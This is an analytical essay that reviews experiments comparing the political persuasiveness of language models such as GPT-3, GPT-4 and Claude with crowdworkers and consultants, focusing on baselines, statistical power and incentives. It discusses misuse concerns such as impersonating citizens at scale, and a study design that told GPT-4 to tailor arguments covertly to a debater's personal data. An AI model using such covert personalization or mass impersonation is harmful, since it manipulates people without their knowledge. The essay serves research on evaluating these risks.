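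How much this matters depends on how widely persuaders differ in persuasiveness, which has to be assumed here. The table gives the model's lead over the crowdworkers again, assuming that the model's messages vary as much as the crowdworkers' do.

| Assumed spread between writers | Study 1, 90% interval | Study 2, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Writers ignored | −1.30 to 1.82 | −1.54 to 0.50 |
| 1 point | −1.33 to 1.85 | −1.59 to 0.55 |
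| 2 points | −1.41 to 1.93 | −1.72 to 0.68 |
| 3 points | −1.54 to 2.06 | −1.91 to 0.87 |

If the spread is 2 points, a fairly good writer (one standard deviation above average) would move readers by 5.4 points in Study 1 instead of 3.4. The correction is modest even with that much spread, because each message had so few readers. If the spread is 3 points, Study 1 no longer passes an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points. Wider intervals weaken the claim of equality but don't change the finding of no significant difference.

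If the messages' persuasive effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, a new study with 50 writers and 50 model messages would have a 90% margin of error of about 0.66 points, no matter how many people read the messages. To show equivalence within half a point, researchers would have to recruit more writers.

Adding a term for writers would not establish whom the result applies to, either. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, points out that the usual argument for testing many items assumes they are a random or representative sample of something. These 50 writers were Prolific members who already favored the policy and accepted a short writing task. Another sample drawn in the same way would probably do about as well, but the calculation does not support conclusions about the general public, let alone professional writers.

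### Everyday people as a benchmark

Bai and colleagues chose lay persuaders deliberately. They wrote that models may already have caught up with everyday people, and called this "a critical benchmark of human-like performance". The benchmark suits one of the misuses they worry about, in which someone uses a model to impersonate large numbers of citizens in online comments, letters to newspapers and messages to elected representatives. Those texts would stand in for ordinary people's, so ordinary people are the right comparison. About 94% of those who read a GPT-3.5 message in Study 2 thought a human had written it, almost the same share as for the crowdworkers' messages. The model wouldn't need to match people exactly for this purpose, because it could make up for slightly weaker messages by producing far more of them.

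The researchers cautioned that their writers were not political consultants or professional campaigners, and that such experts might write more persuasive appeals than the models, "at least at present". If so, they expected campaigns with less money to make the most use of model-written messages.

They were more confident that their results would hold for newer models. In November 2023 they gave GPT-4 the prompt from Study 1, found its messages linguistically similar to GPT-3's, and inferred that the effects would probably persist. That inference is weak because, in their own data, the crowdworkers' and models' messages differed clearly in vocabulary, formality and use of "I" but had similar average effects. Such differences in wording therefore seem to be a poor predictor of persuasiveness.

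The article's abstract includes the qualification about lay writers, but retellings sometimes omit it. For example, Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, quotes Robb Willer, who led the research team, as finding AI messages "about as persuasive as those developed by people".

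## Whether short written messages leave room for skill to show

Neither Anthropic nor Bai's group found a significant difference between models and crowdworkers on short static messages. The crowdworkers may have set a low bar that better writers would have cleared easily. But a short text may also move opinion so little, whoever writes it, that good and ordinary writers end up with similar scores. That is the ceiling explanation. Both explanations predict the tie that researchers keep finding, and they disagree about comparisons that are much rarer:

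| Comparison of static messages | If crowdworkers set a low bar | If the format has a low ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Model and crowdworkers | About level | About level |
| Experts and crowdworkers | Experts clearly ahead | About level |
| Experts and model | Experts clearly ahead | About level |

Both could be partly true, since a ceiling might shrink the experts' lead without removing it.

### Twenty-four models on ten issues

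Most of the support for the ceiling explanation comes from *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment with 24 models run in April and May 2024. Twenty-two were open models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are not public, so Hackenburg and colleagues assumed 300 billion parameters for each. The open models all received the same brief training in following instructions, so that differences between them would mostly reflect size.

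Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten positions on US policy, such as abolishing the electoral college. The researchers recruited 25,982 American adults. About 75% read one model-written message, 5% read a human-written one, and the rest read no message. Everyone then rated their support for the position from 0 to 100.

The human baseline consisted of ten messages, one per issue. Researchers had written them for an earlier experiment, which found them persuasive. They are a stronger baseline than the average crowdworker's text, though the writers were not campaign professionals.

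A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters matched the human messages and the two largest models, and no model significantly beat the human messages. On the fitted curve, each doubling in size adds about 0.9 points, so growing from 1 to 2 billion parameters helps as much as growing from 100 to 200 billion. A curve that levels off more sharply fitted the data better, and it predicts that a model ten times larger than the assumed 300 billion parameters would gain less than a point. A power law fitted somewhat worse, but under it much larger models could gain perhaps 5 points.

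To find out why larger models did better at all, the researchers checked whether each message was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 out of 3 or lower on these checks persuaded nobody, while the two largest had perfect scores. After adjusting for this score, the researchers no longer found a significant link between size and persuasiveness. Message length, reading level and emotional or moral language did not predict persuasiveness either.

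In the 2024 preprint *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues wrote that task completion "appears to account for" the larger models' advantage. The journal version is more cautious, saying that task completion may account for it and stressing that the analysis was exploratory.

According to the ceiling explanation, a 200-word message needs to be coherent and on the right side, and little else a writer adds makes much difference. That would explain why a small model, Claude 3 Opus and a set of pretested human messages all scored about the same. A defender of the low-bar explanation can answer that none of these messages came from an expert persuader. Nobody had trained the models to persuade, and their prompts were a sentence or two long. Persuasiveness may level off once models become competent writers, which leaves open how an exceptional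 writer would do.

The study also contains evidence against a strict ceiling. After allowing for the issue and the model, the messages' true effects had a standard deviation of 3.42 points. A message one standard deviation above average would move readers by about 9.2 points, and one equally far below by about 2.4. Garbled texts from the smallest models probably account for part of this spread, but some short messages still seem to work much better than others. The study had too few messages per writer to test whether any writer can reliably produce the more persuasive ones.

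The ties are also imprecise. Based on the assignment probabilities, about 350 people read the messages of Qwen1.5-7B, the 7-billion-parameter model, and about 2,400 read Claude's. Assuming readers' ratings had a spread of 25 points, the margin of error for the gap between the two models is about 3.3 points, including the variation between messages. For the gap between Claude and the ten human messages, it is about 3 points. The study could easily have missed a 2-point lead for either side.

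Other attempts to improve on a plain static message have mostly failed, as the ceiling explanation predicts. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 tailor messages to individual readers and found no significant gain over untailored ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear gain from tailoring either.

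Conversation may leave more room for skill to show than short written messages do, though the evidence is mixed. The Decoder reported that conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message, which suggests that the format had limited the models. Chen and colleagues point out that the model-size experiment covered only single messages and models up to 2024. When they tested newer models in conversation, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

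### Political consultants against GPT-4

If crowdworkers' lack of skill is the problem, professional writers should do better. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested professionals against GPT-4 in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*. Eight consultants who worked, or had worked, on political messaging strategy wrote 18 messages of under 200 words, three for each side of three polarized issues. GPT-4 received a nearly identical request and wrote messages of the same average length. In late 2023, 4,955 Americans either read three messages from one source or read no messages, then rated their support for each position.

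GPT-4 led by 3.01 points when the messages argued for the stated position and by 2.35 when they argued against it. Both leads are significant, though the researchers had not preregistered this comparison. They also asked GPT-4 to write in the voice of a committed Democrat or Republican, which did not make it significantly more persuasive overall. Sorting the results by political side shows where GPT-4's advantage came from:

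| GPT-4's lead over the consultants, in points | Right-leaning message | Left-leaning message |
|---|---|---|
| Whether US elections are rigged | 4.14 | 0.86 |
| Deporting illegal immigrants | 3.39 | −0.07 |
| Vaccine mandates | 6.27 | 1.49 |
| Average | 4.60 | 0.76 |

All eight consultants were Democrats. On the left-leaning messages, which they presumably believed, none of the differences was significant. This seems to support the ceiling explanation, because people who persuade for a living did no better than a model given a one-sentence request.

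GPT-4's right-leaning messages beat the consultants' by 4.6 points on average in the same format, so a short text does leave room for one writer to do noticeably worse than another. The consultants' right-leaning messages were about as long as their left-leaning ones, so their length doesn't suggest less effort. The consultants may have been worse at defending views they opposed.

Luck in the choice of messages could explain part of the gap. Each cell of the table compares three human messages with three by GPT-4. If messages vary as much as they did in the model-size experiment, that variation alone gives each cell a standard error of about 2.8 points. Averaging over nine messages per side reduces this standard error to about 1.6 points, so the overall right-leaning lead would probably remain.

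Hackenburg and colleagues also doubted that their study showed the consultants at their best. Consultants may be more used to writing slogans, speeches and debate rebuttals than messages of 8 to 12 sentences, and they may normally work in teams or spend weeks on a text. If so, their skills may not have transferred well to this task, and they too may have been a weaker baseline than their job title suggests. The study had no crowdworkers, so it can't show whether the consultants wrote better messages than amateurs would have. On balance, it favors a mild version of the ceiling explanation, in which competent writers who believe their case score about the same.

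### Seven studies and several kinds of human

Pooling studies may not get around these small samples of writers. The average difference of 0.02 that Hölbling and colleagues found between models and people comes from 12 estimates in seven studies. This figure is a Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a slight correction for small samples. Dividing by the spread puts results from different scales into the same unit.

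I² was 76%, which means that 76% of the variation among the estimates goes beyond what sampling error would produce. It would be near zero if all 12 comparisons had the same true difference. Calculated from the published interval, the standard deviation of the true differences is roughly 0.11, so a new study of the same general kind could have a true difference anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.25. On the scale that Bai's group used for the smoking ban, that range runs from a human lead of more than 2 points to a model lead of nearly 3. The crowdworkers' whole effect in that experiment was 3.36 points.

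Hölbling and colleagues looked for causes of this variation by coding each study's model, format, topic, text length, personalization, participants, recruitment platform and outcome. Their table of all the coded features does not include the human persuaders' skill. The closest entry, participant type, only distinguishes the general population from educated people.

This matters because the human side differed greatly between studies. The vaccination study, by Karinshak and colleagues, used official messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as Noels and colleagues note. An earlier study by Chen's group used campaign video advertisements. Sorting the 12 estimates by who or what the models faced gives:

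| Human side | Estimates | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (policy messages, debates, quiz chats) | 5 | 2,916 |
| Campaign video advertisements | 2 | 8,411 |
| Real propaganda | 1 | 4,116 |
| Official vaccination messages | 2 | 1,245 |
| Health stories | 2 | 734 |

Only about a sixth of the participants took part in a comparison with crowdworkers, although the averaging method gives small studies more weight than their share of participants. The pooled result therefore averages over several questions, and it doesn't show whether models match amateurs, professionals or both.

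Hölbling's team also tried to explain the variation using model, format and topic together. The combined analysis explained 82% of the variation, but it estimates six numbers from 12 data points, and the researchers warn that it may be overfitted, meaning that it may describe chance patterns in these particular studies. Its estimate for format is unstable. When format was considered alone, static messages lowered the models' standing relative to people by 0.05 standard deviations, which was not significant. In the combined analysis, they lowered it by 0.49, and GPT-3 appeared more persuasive than GPT-4.

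The search for studies ended on May 22, 2025, so the average leaves out experiments published since. Neither the model-size experiment nor the consultant study is among the seven.

### A direct test of the two explanations

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need amateurs and experts to write static messages on the same issues, at the same length and for the same pool of readers. Each writer should cover several issues and argue positions they accept, to avoid the problem with the consultants. If the experts were clearly more persuasive, that would support the view that crowdworkers are a weak baseline, while a difference within a narrow equivalence margin would support the view that short messages leave little room for skill.

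Another group could hold live conversations, where skill does seem to make a difference. Hackenburg and colleagues found that amateurs selected for skill moved opinion by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for randomly chosen amateurs. If the experts had an advantage in conversation but not in writing, the format would be the likely reason.

Such a study would have to be large. The figures below show how many readers each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between experts and amateurs. They assume the same spread between readers as in Bai's smoking-ban study, a spread of 2 points between writers' messages, and one message per writer.

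| Writers per group | Readers per group for a 2-point difference | Readers per group for a 1-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,500 | No number is enough |
| 50 | 770 | No number is enough |
| 100 | 630 | 5,700 |
| 200 | 570 | 3,100 |

The consultant study had eight expert writers. Recruiting 50 would be hard but possible, and would be enough to detect a 2-point lead.

Nobody seems to have run this test on political messages. Outside AI research, *Crowdsourced peer- versus expert-written smoking-cessation messages* (Coley, Sadasivam and Williams, 2013) compared messages written by smokers with messages written by experts to get other smokers to use a website for quitting. The smokers knew from experience what other smokers worry about, so the comparison mixes writing skill with shared experience.

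The closest study with a language model is *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), which tested charity appeals of up to 280 characters. Readers divided a 10-cent bonus between themselves and six charities. In one experiment, 16 students with training in behavioral science wrote the human appeals. In the other, 164 crowdworkers wrote them, with a $10 prize for writing one of the ten best. Both experiments used the same set of appeals from OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

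| Human writers | Share of bonus given to a human-written appeal | Share given to a GPT-4.5 appeal | GPT-4.5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained students | 12.7% | 14.2% | 1.5 points |
| Crowdworkers | 10.5% | 13.3% | 2.8 points |

GPT-4.5 beat both the crowdworkers and the students, so even 280 characters left some room for a difference. Its lead over the crowdworkers was larger, and Caffier and colleagues suggest that the students may have been better writers. But the two human groups were never compared on the same readers. The two leads differ by 1.3 points, with a standard error of roughly 1.2 based on the published test results, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The students also had no special training in fundraising, which makes them a weak stand-in for experts.

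## The GPT-4 debate experiment and its human opponents

Skill may matter more in a live debate than in a short written message. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Salvi and colleagues staged 600 live debates in which participants faced either GPT-4 or a Prolific crowdworker. They reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* in May 2025 that GPT-4 was "on par with" the human opponents, and that it outperformed them when given a few facts about the person it was debating. A correction in September 2026 weakened the evidence that those facts explained its advantage.

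### Ten minutes against a stranger

The 900 participants first gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers' platform then matched each participant with an opponent and randomly assigned them one of 30 propositions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and a side. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before learning which side they would argue. They had four minutes to write an opening, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion, then rated their agreement again.

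Half of the debates were personalized, meaning that GPT-4, or one person in a debate between two people, could see the opponent's survey answers. The researchers told GPT-4 to use the answers to make its arguments more convincing to that person, but never to mention them.

The researchers told the human debaters to be as persuasive as possible, but paid them about $3.15 for completing the debate, whether or not they persuaded anyone. Each person could debate only once, which kept some debaters from gaining more experience than others but also meant that nobody could learn from a first attempt.

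Salvi and colleagues discarded 20 debates in which someone had clearly used a chatbot or copied text, and 13 with empty, nonsensical, very short or incomplete answers. Other workers then completed replacement debates. Removing the unusable answers probably raised the human baseline slightly. Removing the chatbot-written arguments may have lowered it, if they were better than what those workers would have written themselves, but a baseline that included them would no longer have been human.

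### GPT-4's lead in odds and in percentages

The researchers converted every rating into agreement with the opponent. For example, if a participant argued for school uniforms and gave them a final rating of 2, that counted as a 4 for the opponent's side. They compared the odds of a high final rating across conditions, adjusting for the first rating. These odds are the probability of a final rating above a given point on the scale divided by the probability of one at or below it.

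| Opponent | Ratings analyzed | Odds of greater agreement with the opponent (95% interval) | Converted to a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 300 | Reference | 50% |
| Human with personal facts | 150 | −15.7% (−42.2 to +23.0) | 46% (37 to 55) |
| GPT-4 | 150 | +21.9% (−16.2 to +77.3) | 55% (46 to 64) |
| GPT-4 with personal facts | 150 | +81.2% (+26.0 to +160.7) | 64% (56 to 72) |

An 81.2% increase in odds is a smaller increase in probability, so Ticong (2025) overstated the result in *‘Fascinating and Terrifying’* by writing that GPT-4 was 81% more likely to shift opinions. If 30% of people end up agreeing with a human opponent, the odds of agreement are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.812 gives odds of 0.78, which correspond to a probability of 44%. People would then be about 46% more likely to agree with personalized GPT-4 than with a human.

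The percentages in the last column come from a simple conversion:

**percentage = odds ratio ÷ (1 + odds ratio)**

For personalized GPT-4, this is 1.812 ÷ 2.812, or 64.4%, the figure in Salvi and colleagues' abstract. For plain GPT-4, it is 1.219 ÷ 2.219, or 54.9%, with an interval from 45.6% to 63.9%. The top of that interval is almost as high as the figure for personalized GPT-4.

According to the abstract, the 64.4% covers only pairs of debates in which GPT-4 and the human were not equally persuasive. Ties are common on a five-point scale. In the invented example below, everyone starts at 2 in their agreement with the opponent, and the odds in the second row are 81.2% higher than those in the first at every point on the scale.

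| Final agreement with the opponent (invented figures) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After debating a human | 20% | 50% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| After debating personalized GPT-4 | 12% | 44% | 19% | 16% | 9% |

If we pick one person at random from each row, the one who debated GPT-4 ends up agreeing more with their opponent 44% of the time, the one who debated a human agrees more 27% of the time, and the two tie 29% of the time. Leaving out the ties, the person who debated GPT-4 agrees more in 62% of pairs. This is slightly less than 64.4% because the conversion is exact only for a scale with two answers.

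Retellings have often dropped the condition about ties. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* put GPT-4 ahead "64% of the time", and Ticong's headline said AI won 64% of online arguments. Francesco Salvi, the lead author, also left the condition out when he called the result "a landslide" in an interview for Dolan's *Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”* (2025). The debates also had no winners or losers. GPT-4 had no opinion for its human opponent to change, so the 64.4% compares people who debated GPT-4 with different people who debated a human.

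### Personalization after the correction

Of the two versions of GPT-4, only the personalized one significantly outperformed the human opponents. To find out whether personalization helped, researchers have to compare the two versions directly, because one result can be significant and another not even when the gap between them is small or uncertain. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, nevertheless inferred from the preprint that personalization was "crucial".

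The original article reported that comparison as significant (P = 0.04), but the researchers had made a calculation error. In their *Author Correction* (2026), they put the odds 48.7% higher with personalization than without it (interval −2.9% to +127.6%, P = 0.07). They now advise caution about crediting the advantage to personalization alone and suggest that the study was too small to settle the question. If the true advantage is 48.7%, a study would need roughly 350 debates with each version of GPT-4, instead of 150, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

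The correction doesn't change personalized GPT-4's lead over the human opponents, but it makes another reading more plausible, in which GPT-4 was a better debater than the crowdworkers and the personal facts added little. If they added nothing, the two GPT-4 conditions tested the same thing, and averaging them gives odds about 49% higher than for human opponents, with an interval from roughly 10% to 100%. (The similarity to the 48.7% above is a coincidence.) On this reading, plain GPT-4 also had a lead over the human opponents, but 150 debates were too few to show it.

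The corrected article still concludes that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than people did. In its estimates, the information raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7% and lowered the human debaters' odds by 15.7%. The ratio of the two effects on the odds is about 1.8, but its 95% interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 1.0 to 3.1, so the evidence for this claim is also borderline.

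Salvi told Dolan that most people don't know how to tailor arguments on the fly, whereas GPT-4 seemed to do it almost effortlessly. In a debate about universal basic income, for example, GPT-4 presented the policy to Republicans as a source of economic growth and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality. Political campaigns routinely tailor arguments this way. The human debaters had to read their opponent's profile, work out how to use it, and write their arguments in the same few minutes, so their result is weak evidence about what a campaign professional could do with the same facts.

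### Movement away from human opponents

These comparisons all use debates between two people as the baseline. In absolute terms, participants tended to move away from their opponent's position in every condition except personalized GPT-4. The study's preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), reports that average agreement with the opponent, measured on the five-point scale, fell by 0.22 points when the opponent was human and rose by 0.14 when it was personalized GPT-4.

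The difference of 0.36 points matches personalized GPT-4's lead in the published article's simpler linear analysis, which gave an interval from 0.12 to 0.60. More than half of that lead comes from people moving away from their human opponents' positions. With 150 people and a reported standard deviation of 1.18 points, the 95% interval for the rise of 0.14 runs from about −0.05 to 0.33, so the data don't clearly show that personalized GPT-4 moved people towards its side.

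The article describes plain GPT-4 as on par with people, but the human debaters' opponents agreed with them slightly less, on average, after the debate than before. Agreement with plain GPT-4 also fell on average. This is an odd human baseline for persuasion, and a news reader who sees "as persuasive as humans" would hardly guess it. Some individual debaters may still have been persuasive. The changes in debates between two people had a spread of 1.25 points, so many participants moved by a point or more in one direction or the other.

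Salvi and colleagues assigned sides regardless of what participants believed, so movement away from an opponent does not necessarily mean that people held more firmly to their own opinions, as the term often used for it, "backfire effect", suggests. Someone who favored school uniforms might have had to argue against them, facing an opponent who defended them. If that person's support for uniforms then dropped, they had moved away from their opponent but had also changed their mind. On average, participants shifted towards the side they were assigned.

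In the preprint, the researchers suggest that participants partly persuaded themselves, since they wrote their own case before reading their opponent's. Studies of competitive debating support this explanation. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international tournaments that assign sides at random. After 15 minutes of preparation, before anyone had spoken, the two sides' beliefs about relevant facts differed by about 7 percentage points, and after an hour of debate by about 5. Debaters also became more confident that their assigned side had the stronger case, and this gap between the sides did not shrink during the debate.

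If self-persuasion affected the results of the GPT-4 experiment, the human opponents may have been more persuasive than the averages suggest. For example, a person could talk themselves 0.5 points towards their assigned side and the opponent could pull them back by 0.28, for a net change of −0.22. Salvi and colleagues had no control group that would separate self-persuasion from the opponent's effect. The table shows how the persuasive effects would change with the assumed size of self-persuasion.

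| Change from arguing one's side with no opponent (assumed) | Effect of human opponents | Effect of personalized GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | 0.14 |
| −0.22 | 0 | 0.36 |
| −0.50 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

GPT-4's lead is 0.36 points in every row, but the human baseline varies widely. In the first row, human opponents moved people away from the position they argued for. In the last row, they were persuasive, and GPT-4 was slightly more than twice as persuasive.

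Researchers could measure how much a debate as a whole changes opinions by having a control group rate the proposition twice with no debate in between. To isolate the opponent's effect, they would also need people to write an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion for an assigned side without reading anyone's replies.

Conversations with strangers can persuade people. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), an experiment conducted in Hebrew with 200 participants, found significant opinion change in every condition, and participants adopted the views of human and model partners to a similar degree. Because both kinds of partner seem to have had some effect, this tie is more informative than one between two persuaders that may have had none.

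### Limits on the people and on GPT-4

Assigning sides at random could also have weakened the human arguments, because many debaters had to defend views they didn't hold, a difficulty GPT-4 doesn't have. In the consultant study in the previous section, Democratic consultants did much worse against GPT-4 when they wrote right-leaning messages, which suggests that arguing against their own views can put human writers at a disadvantage.

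Salvi and colleagues checked for this problem in two ways. They added the opponent's own initial opinion to the analysis and found no significant effect (P = 0.22). They also repeated the main comparison using only opponents who argued for a position they already agreed with. Personalized GPT-4's lead rose to 122.8%, with an interval from 6.2% to 367.3%.

The researchers take this as a sign that people can credibly play an assigned role, but note that the restricted sample was small. The interval is too wide to support much more than that. It is consistent with a true lead of 300%, but also with one of 10%, which would mean that sincere human debaters were nearly as persuasive as personalized GPT-4. Rating one's agreement with a proposition at 4 out of 5 also shows much less conviction than choosing to campaign for it.

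Believing in their assigned side may make little difference to how well people argue if they practice arguing both sides. Schwardmann and colleagues found that tournament debaters scored slightly higher when their beliefs fitted their assigned side, but the difference was only marginally significant. Crowdworkers have no such practice, so the result may not apply to them.

Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that the time limits may have made the human debaters less creative and persuasive. Ten minutes is very little for someone who has just learned the topic and must also type. The choice of topics partly offset this disadvantage and left GPT-4 less opportunity to use its broad factual knowledge. The researchers kept only propositions for which anyone could quickly think of arguments on both sides, and ruled out those that required technical knowledge or research. For example, they rejected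 a question about the US Senate's filibuster as too technical and one about the human causes of climate change because it called for data.

Salvi and colleagues also limited GPT-4's arguments to one or two sentences per stage, and prompted it to be concise and not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. The human debaters wrote longer texts that were easier to read, with more stories and more appeals to shared identity, while GPT-4 relied more on logic and facts. The length limit was the same in every GPT-4 condition, so the experiment can't show how it affected GPT-4's persuasiveness. Longer replies could have answered more of the other side's points, or they could have bored the reader. Salvi and colleagues also used a very simple prompt and suggested that better prompts or further training could make the model more persuasive.

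Apart from their arguments, the opponents also differed in how often participants identified them correctly. About three quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 correctly guessed that it was an AI, while those who debated a person did no better than chance (52% correct). Participants who thought they were facing an AI moved more towards their opponent, with odds 37.4% higher (interval 3.0% to 83.3%).

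One possible explanation is that people find it easier to concede a point to a machine than to another person, which would put human opponents at a disadvantage that better arguments might not remove. Good arguments could also have led participants to guess that their opponent was an AI. Adjusting for these guesses reduced personalized GPT-4's lead from 81.2% to 70.2%, which was still significant, so the guesses don't seem to explain most of the lead.

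Both sides faced limits, and this experiment can't show which side was held back more. The tie between plain GPT-4 and the crowdworkers applies to short, timed debates on easy topics, and even there the result is imprecise. The researchers would have needed about seven times as many debates to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 21.9%.

### The case for expert opponents

Science Media Centre Spain's *In online debates, GPT-4 can be more persuasive than humans* (2025) collected reactions from three outside experts, none of whom discussed whether the human debaters were good at persuading people. David Losada, a computer scientist, pointed out that the debates had a restricted length and structure and that the participants were mainly American users of one research platform. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, who had reanalyzed Anthropic's data, found it disturbing that GPT-4 could convince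 people better than "a real person".

Salvi and colleagues called for a sample that better reflects the full range of human persuasive skill. They also proposed testing GPT-4 against people who take part in competitive debating, political campaigns or public communication. Hackenburg's group later made this comparison with newer models.

If experts replaced the crowdworkers but each still debated only once, researchers would have too few ratings to tell who the best persuaders were, as with Anthropic's writers. With a spread of 1.25 points between participants' changes, they would need about 100 debates by the same person to estimate that person's average effect to within a quarter of a point.

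## Pay, time and chatbot use among the human persuaders

Researchers can raise a human baseline by recruiting experts, but the pay and time they give crowdworkers can also change it. The same person may argue less well under a time limit for a flat fee than with several hours and a bonus that depends on how persuasive they are. Crowdworkers can also secretly have a chatbot write their arguments, in which case the "human" result partly measures a language model.

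### What a share in a prize is worth

Salvi and colleagues paid their debaters a flat fee. Flat pay still gives workers some reason to do decent work, because if their submission is rejected they lose the fee and their approval rating falls. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, measured this effect with a proofreading task on Mechanical Turk. Workers without a bonus found about 1.5 fewer of the text's 20 typos when the fee was guaranteed to anyone who found at least one. But the fear of rejection only pushes people towards acceptable work, since a debater who fills every box with sensible sentences is safe from rejection even if the argument is unconvincing.

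Many persuasion researchers therefore add a prize. The policy-message study offered $100 to the best of 50 writers. If all 50 are equally good, each has a 2% chance of winning:

**expected reward = $100 × 1/50 = $2**

The reward for working harder is smaller, because it depends on how much the extra work improves a writer's chances. Each message in the smoking-ban study had about six readers, and their ratings had a spread of about 12 points, so a message's average score has a standard error of almost 5 points. If these ratings decide the winner, a writer who makes their message one point more persuasive, nearly a third better than the average message, raises their chance of winning from 2% to about 3%. The increase is worth about $1, or five minutes' pay at $12 an hour. If the other 49 writers put in the same extra work, everyone's chance goes back to 2%.

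A $100 prize could motivate people more than its expected value would suggest. Lotteries sell well despite their poor odds, and writers who didn't know how many others were competing may have overestimated their chances. Nobody measured whether the prize had this effect.

Other researchers have split the money into smaller prizes. In their quiz experiment, Liu, Salvi and colleagues offered £10 to each of the 50 most persuasive of their 354 human persuaders. The study first appeared in May 2025 under a different title, *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, and with the authors in a different order (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025).

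| Experiment | Prize | Chance of winning, if all are equally good | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, smoking ban | $100 for the best of 50 | 2% | $2.00 |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | £10 for the best 50 of 354 | 14% | £1.41 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, ordinary crowdworkers | £10 for the top tenth of 132 | 10% | £1.00 |
| Caffier and colleagues | $10 for the best 10 of 164 | 6% | $0.61 |
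| Salvi and colleagues | None | – | 0 |

Many small prizes give more people a realistic chance of winning, but each person can win less. None of these schemes offers the average crowdworker more than a couple of dollars or pounds for being persuasive.

### Whether bonuses improve the work

Testing whether bonuses make crowdworkers more persuasive would require randomly assigning them to different pay schemes for the same persuasion task, and nobody seems to have done this. Hackenburg's group gave stronger persuaders higher pay and £1,000 prizes, but those people also differed in how they were chosen and how much they had practiced, so the effect of the money can't be isolated.

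The best evidence comes from other kinds of crowdwork. In the proofreading task, Ho and colleagues paid everyone $0.50 and offered some workers another $1 for finding at least 75% of the typos that others had found. Workers offered this bonus found 1.3 more typos on average. An unconditional extra dollar had about the same effect but cost $1.50 per worker in total, compared with $0.97 for the conditional bonus.

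The bonus's effect depended on its size and on how many typos workers had to find to earn it. An offer of $0.05 did little or nothing. Thresholds of 25% and 75% of the typos both seemed to help, although the evidence for 25% was weaker. Workers who had to find every typo did no better than those offered no bonus, and Ho and colleagues suggest that some gave up because the target looked unattainable. A single prize for the best of 50 writers has some of the same problem.

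Bonuses also had little effect on how accurately workers transcribed handwriting or heavily accented speech. In those tasks, people who spent longer did not do better, whereas in proofreading each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found. Ho's team concluded that a bonus helps only if extra effort can improve the result. They recommend running a small pilot with flat pay and plotting the time people spend against the quality of their work. *Incentive-Tuning*, a 2026 guide to paying crowdworkers in studies of human-AI decision-making, also recommends pilots and warns that large bonuses may not improve the work.

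How much effort helps a persuader probably depends on the format. If there is a low limit to how persuasive short messages can be, another half hour of polishing will hardly change readers' ratings. Effort may help more in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the groups of persuaders who made more fact-checkable claims per conversation also changed opinions more, both among the human groups and among the models. A motivated person can look for more facts and type faster, though a correlation between groups doesn't prove that doing so would make any one persuader more persuasive.

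A direct test on static messages would have to be about as large as the comparison of experts with amateurs described earlier.

### Word counts, clocks and missing feedback

Crowdworkers who are given a minimum length can stop once they reach it. In the smoking-ban study, they wrote messages closer to the minimum than to the requested length, while GPT-3, for which writing more takes no effort, nearly reached the requested length. Writing less probably didn't make the crowdworkers' messages much less persuasive, since length did not predict persuasiveness in the experiment with 24 models.

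Time limits are a more serious handicap in conversation, because people type more slowly than models generate text. Hackenburg's champion debaters took about 95 seconds to read, think and type a reply of 54 words, or 34 words a minute. The chat software also prevented human persuaders from pasting text, or from typing while they waited for the other person's reply. The researchers acknowledge that their interface may have slowed people down compared with settings such as campaigning by text message, where a worker could keep a file of prepared paragraphs.

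Persuaders in that project also weren't told how much they had changed anyone's views, except for the debaters who came back for coaching. Without such feedback, practice teaches people how the software works and how strangers tend to respond, but not which of their arguments succeed. It isn't clear that feedback would have helped much. When the debaters later received it, along with eight hours of coaching, their average effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not significant. The human persuaders did not become less effective over a series of conversations, so fatigue doesn't seem to have been a problem.

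### Paid persuaders against Claude in a live quiz

Schoenegger and colleagues offered their bonuses because earlier studies had given human persuaders no incentive at all, or as little as $0.50 per success.

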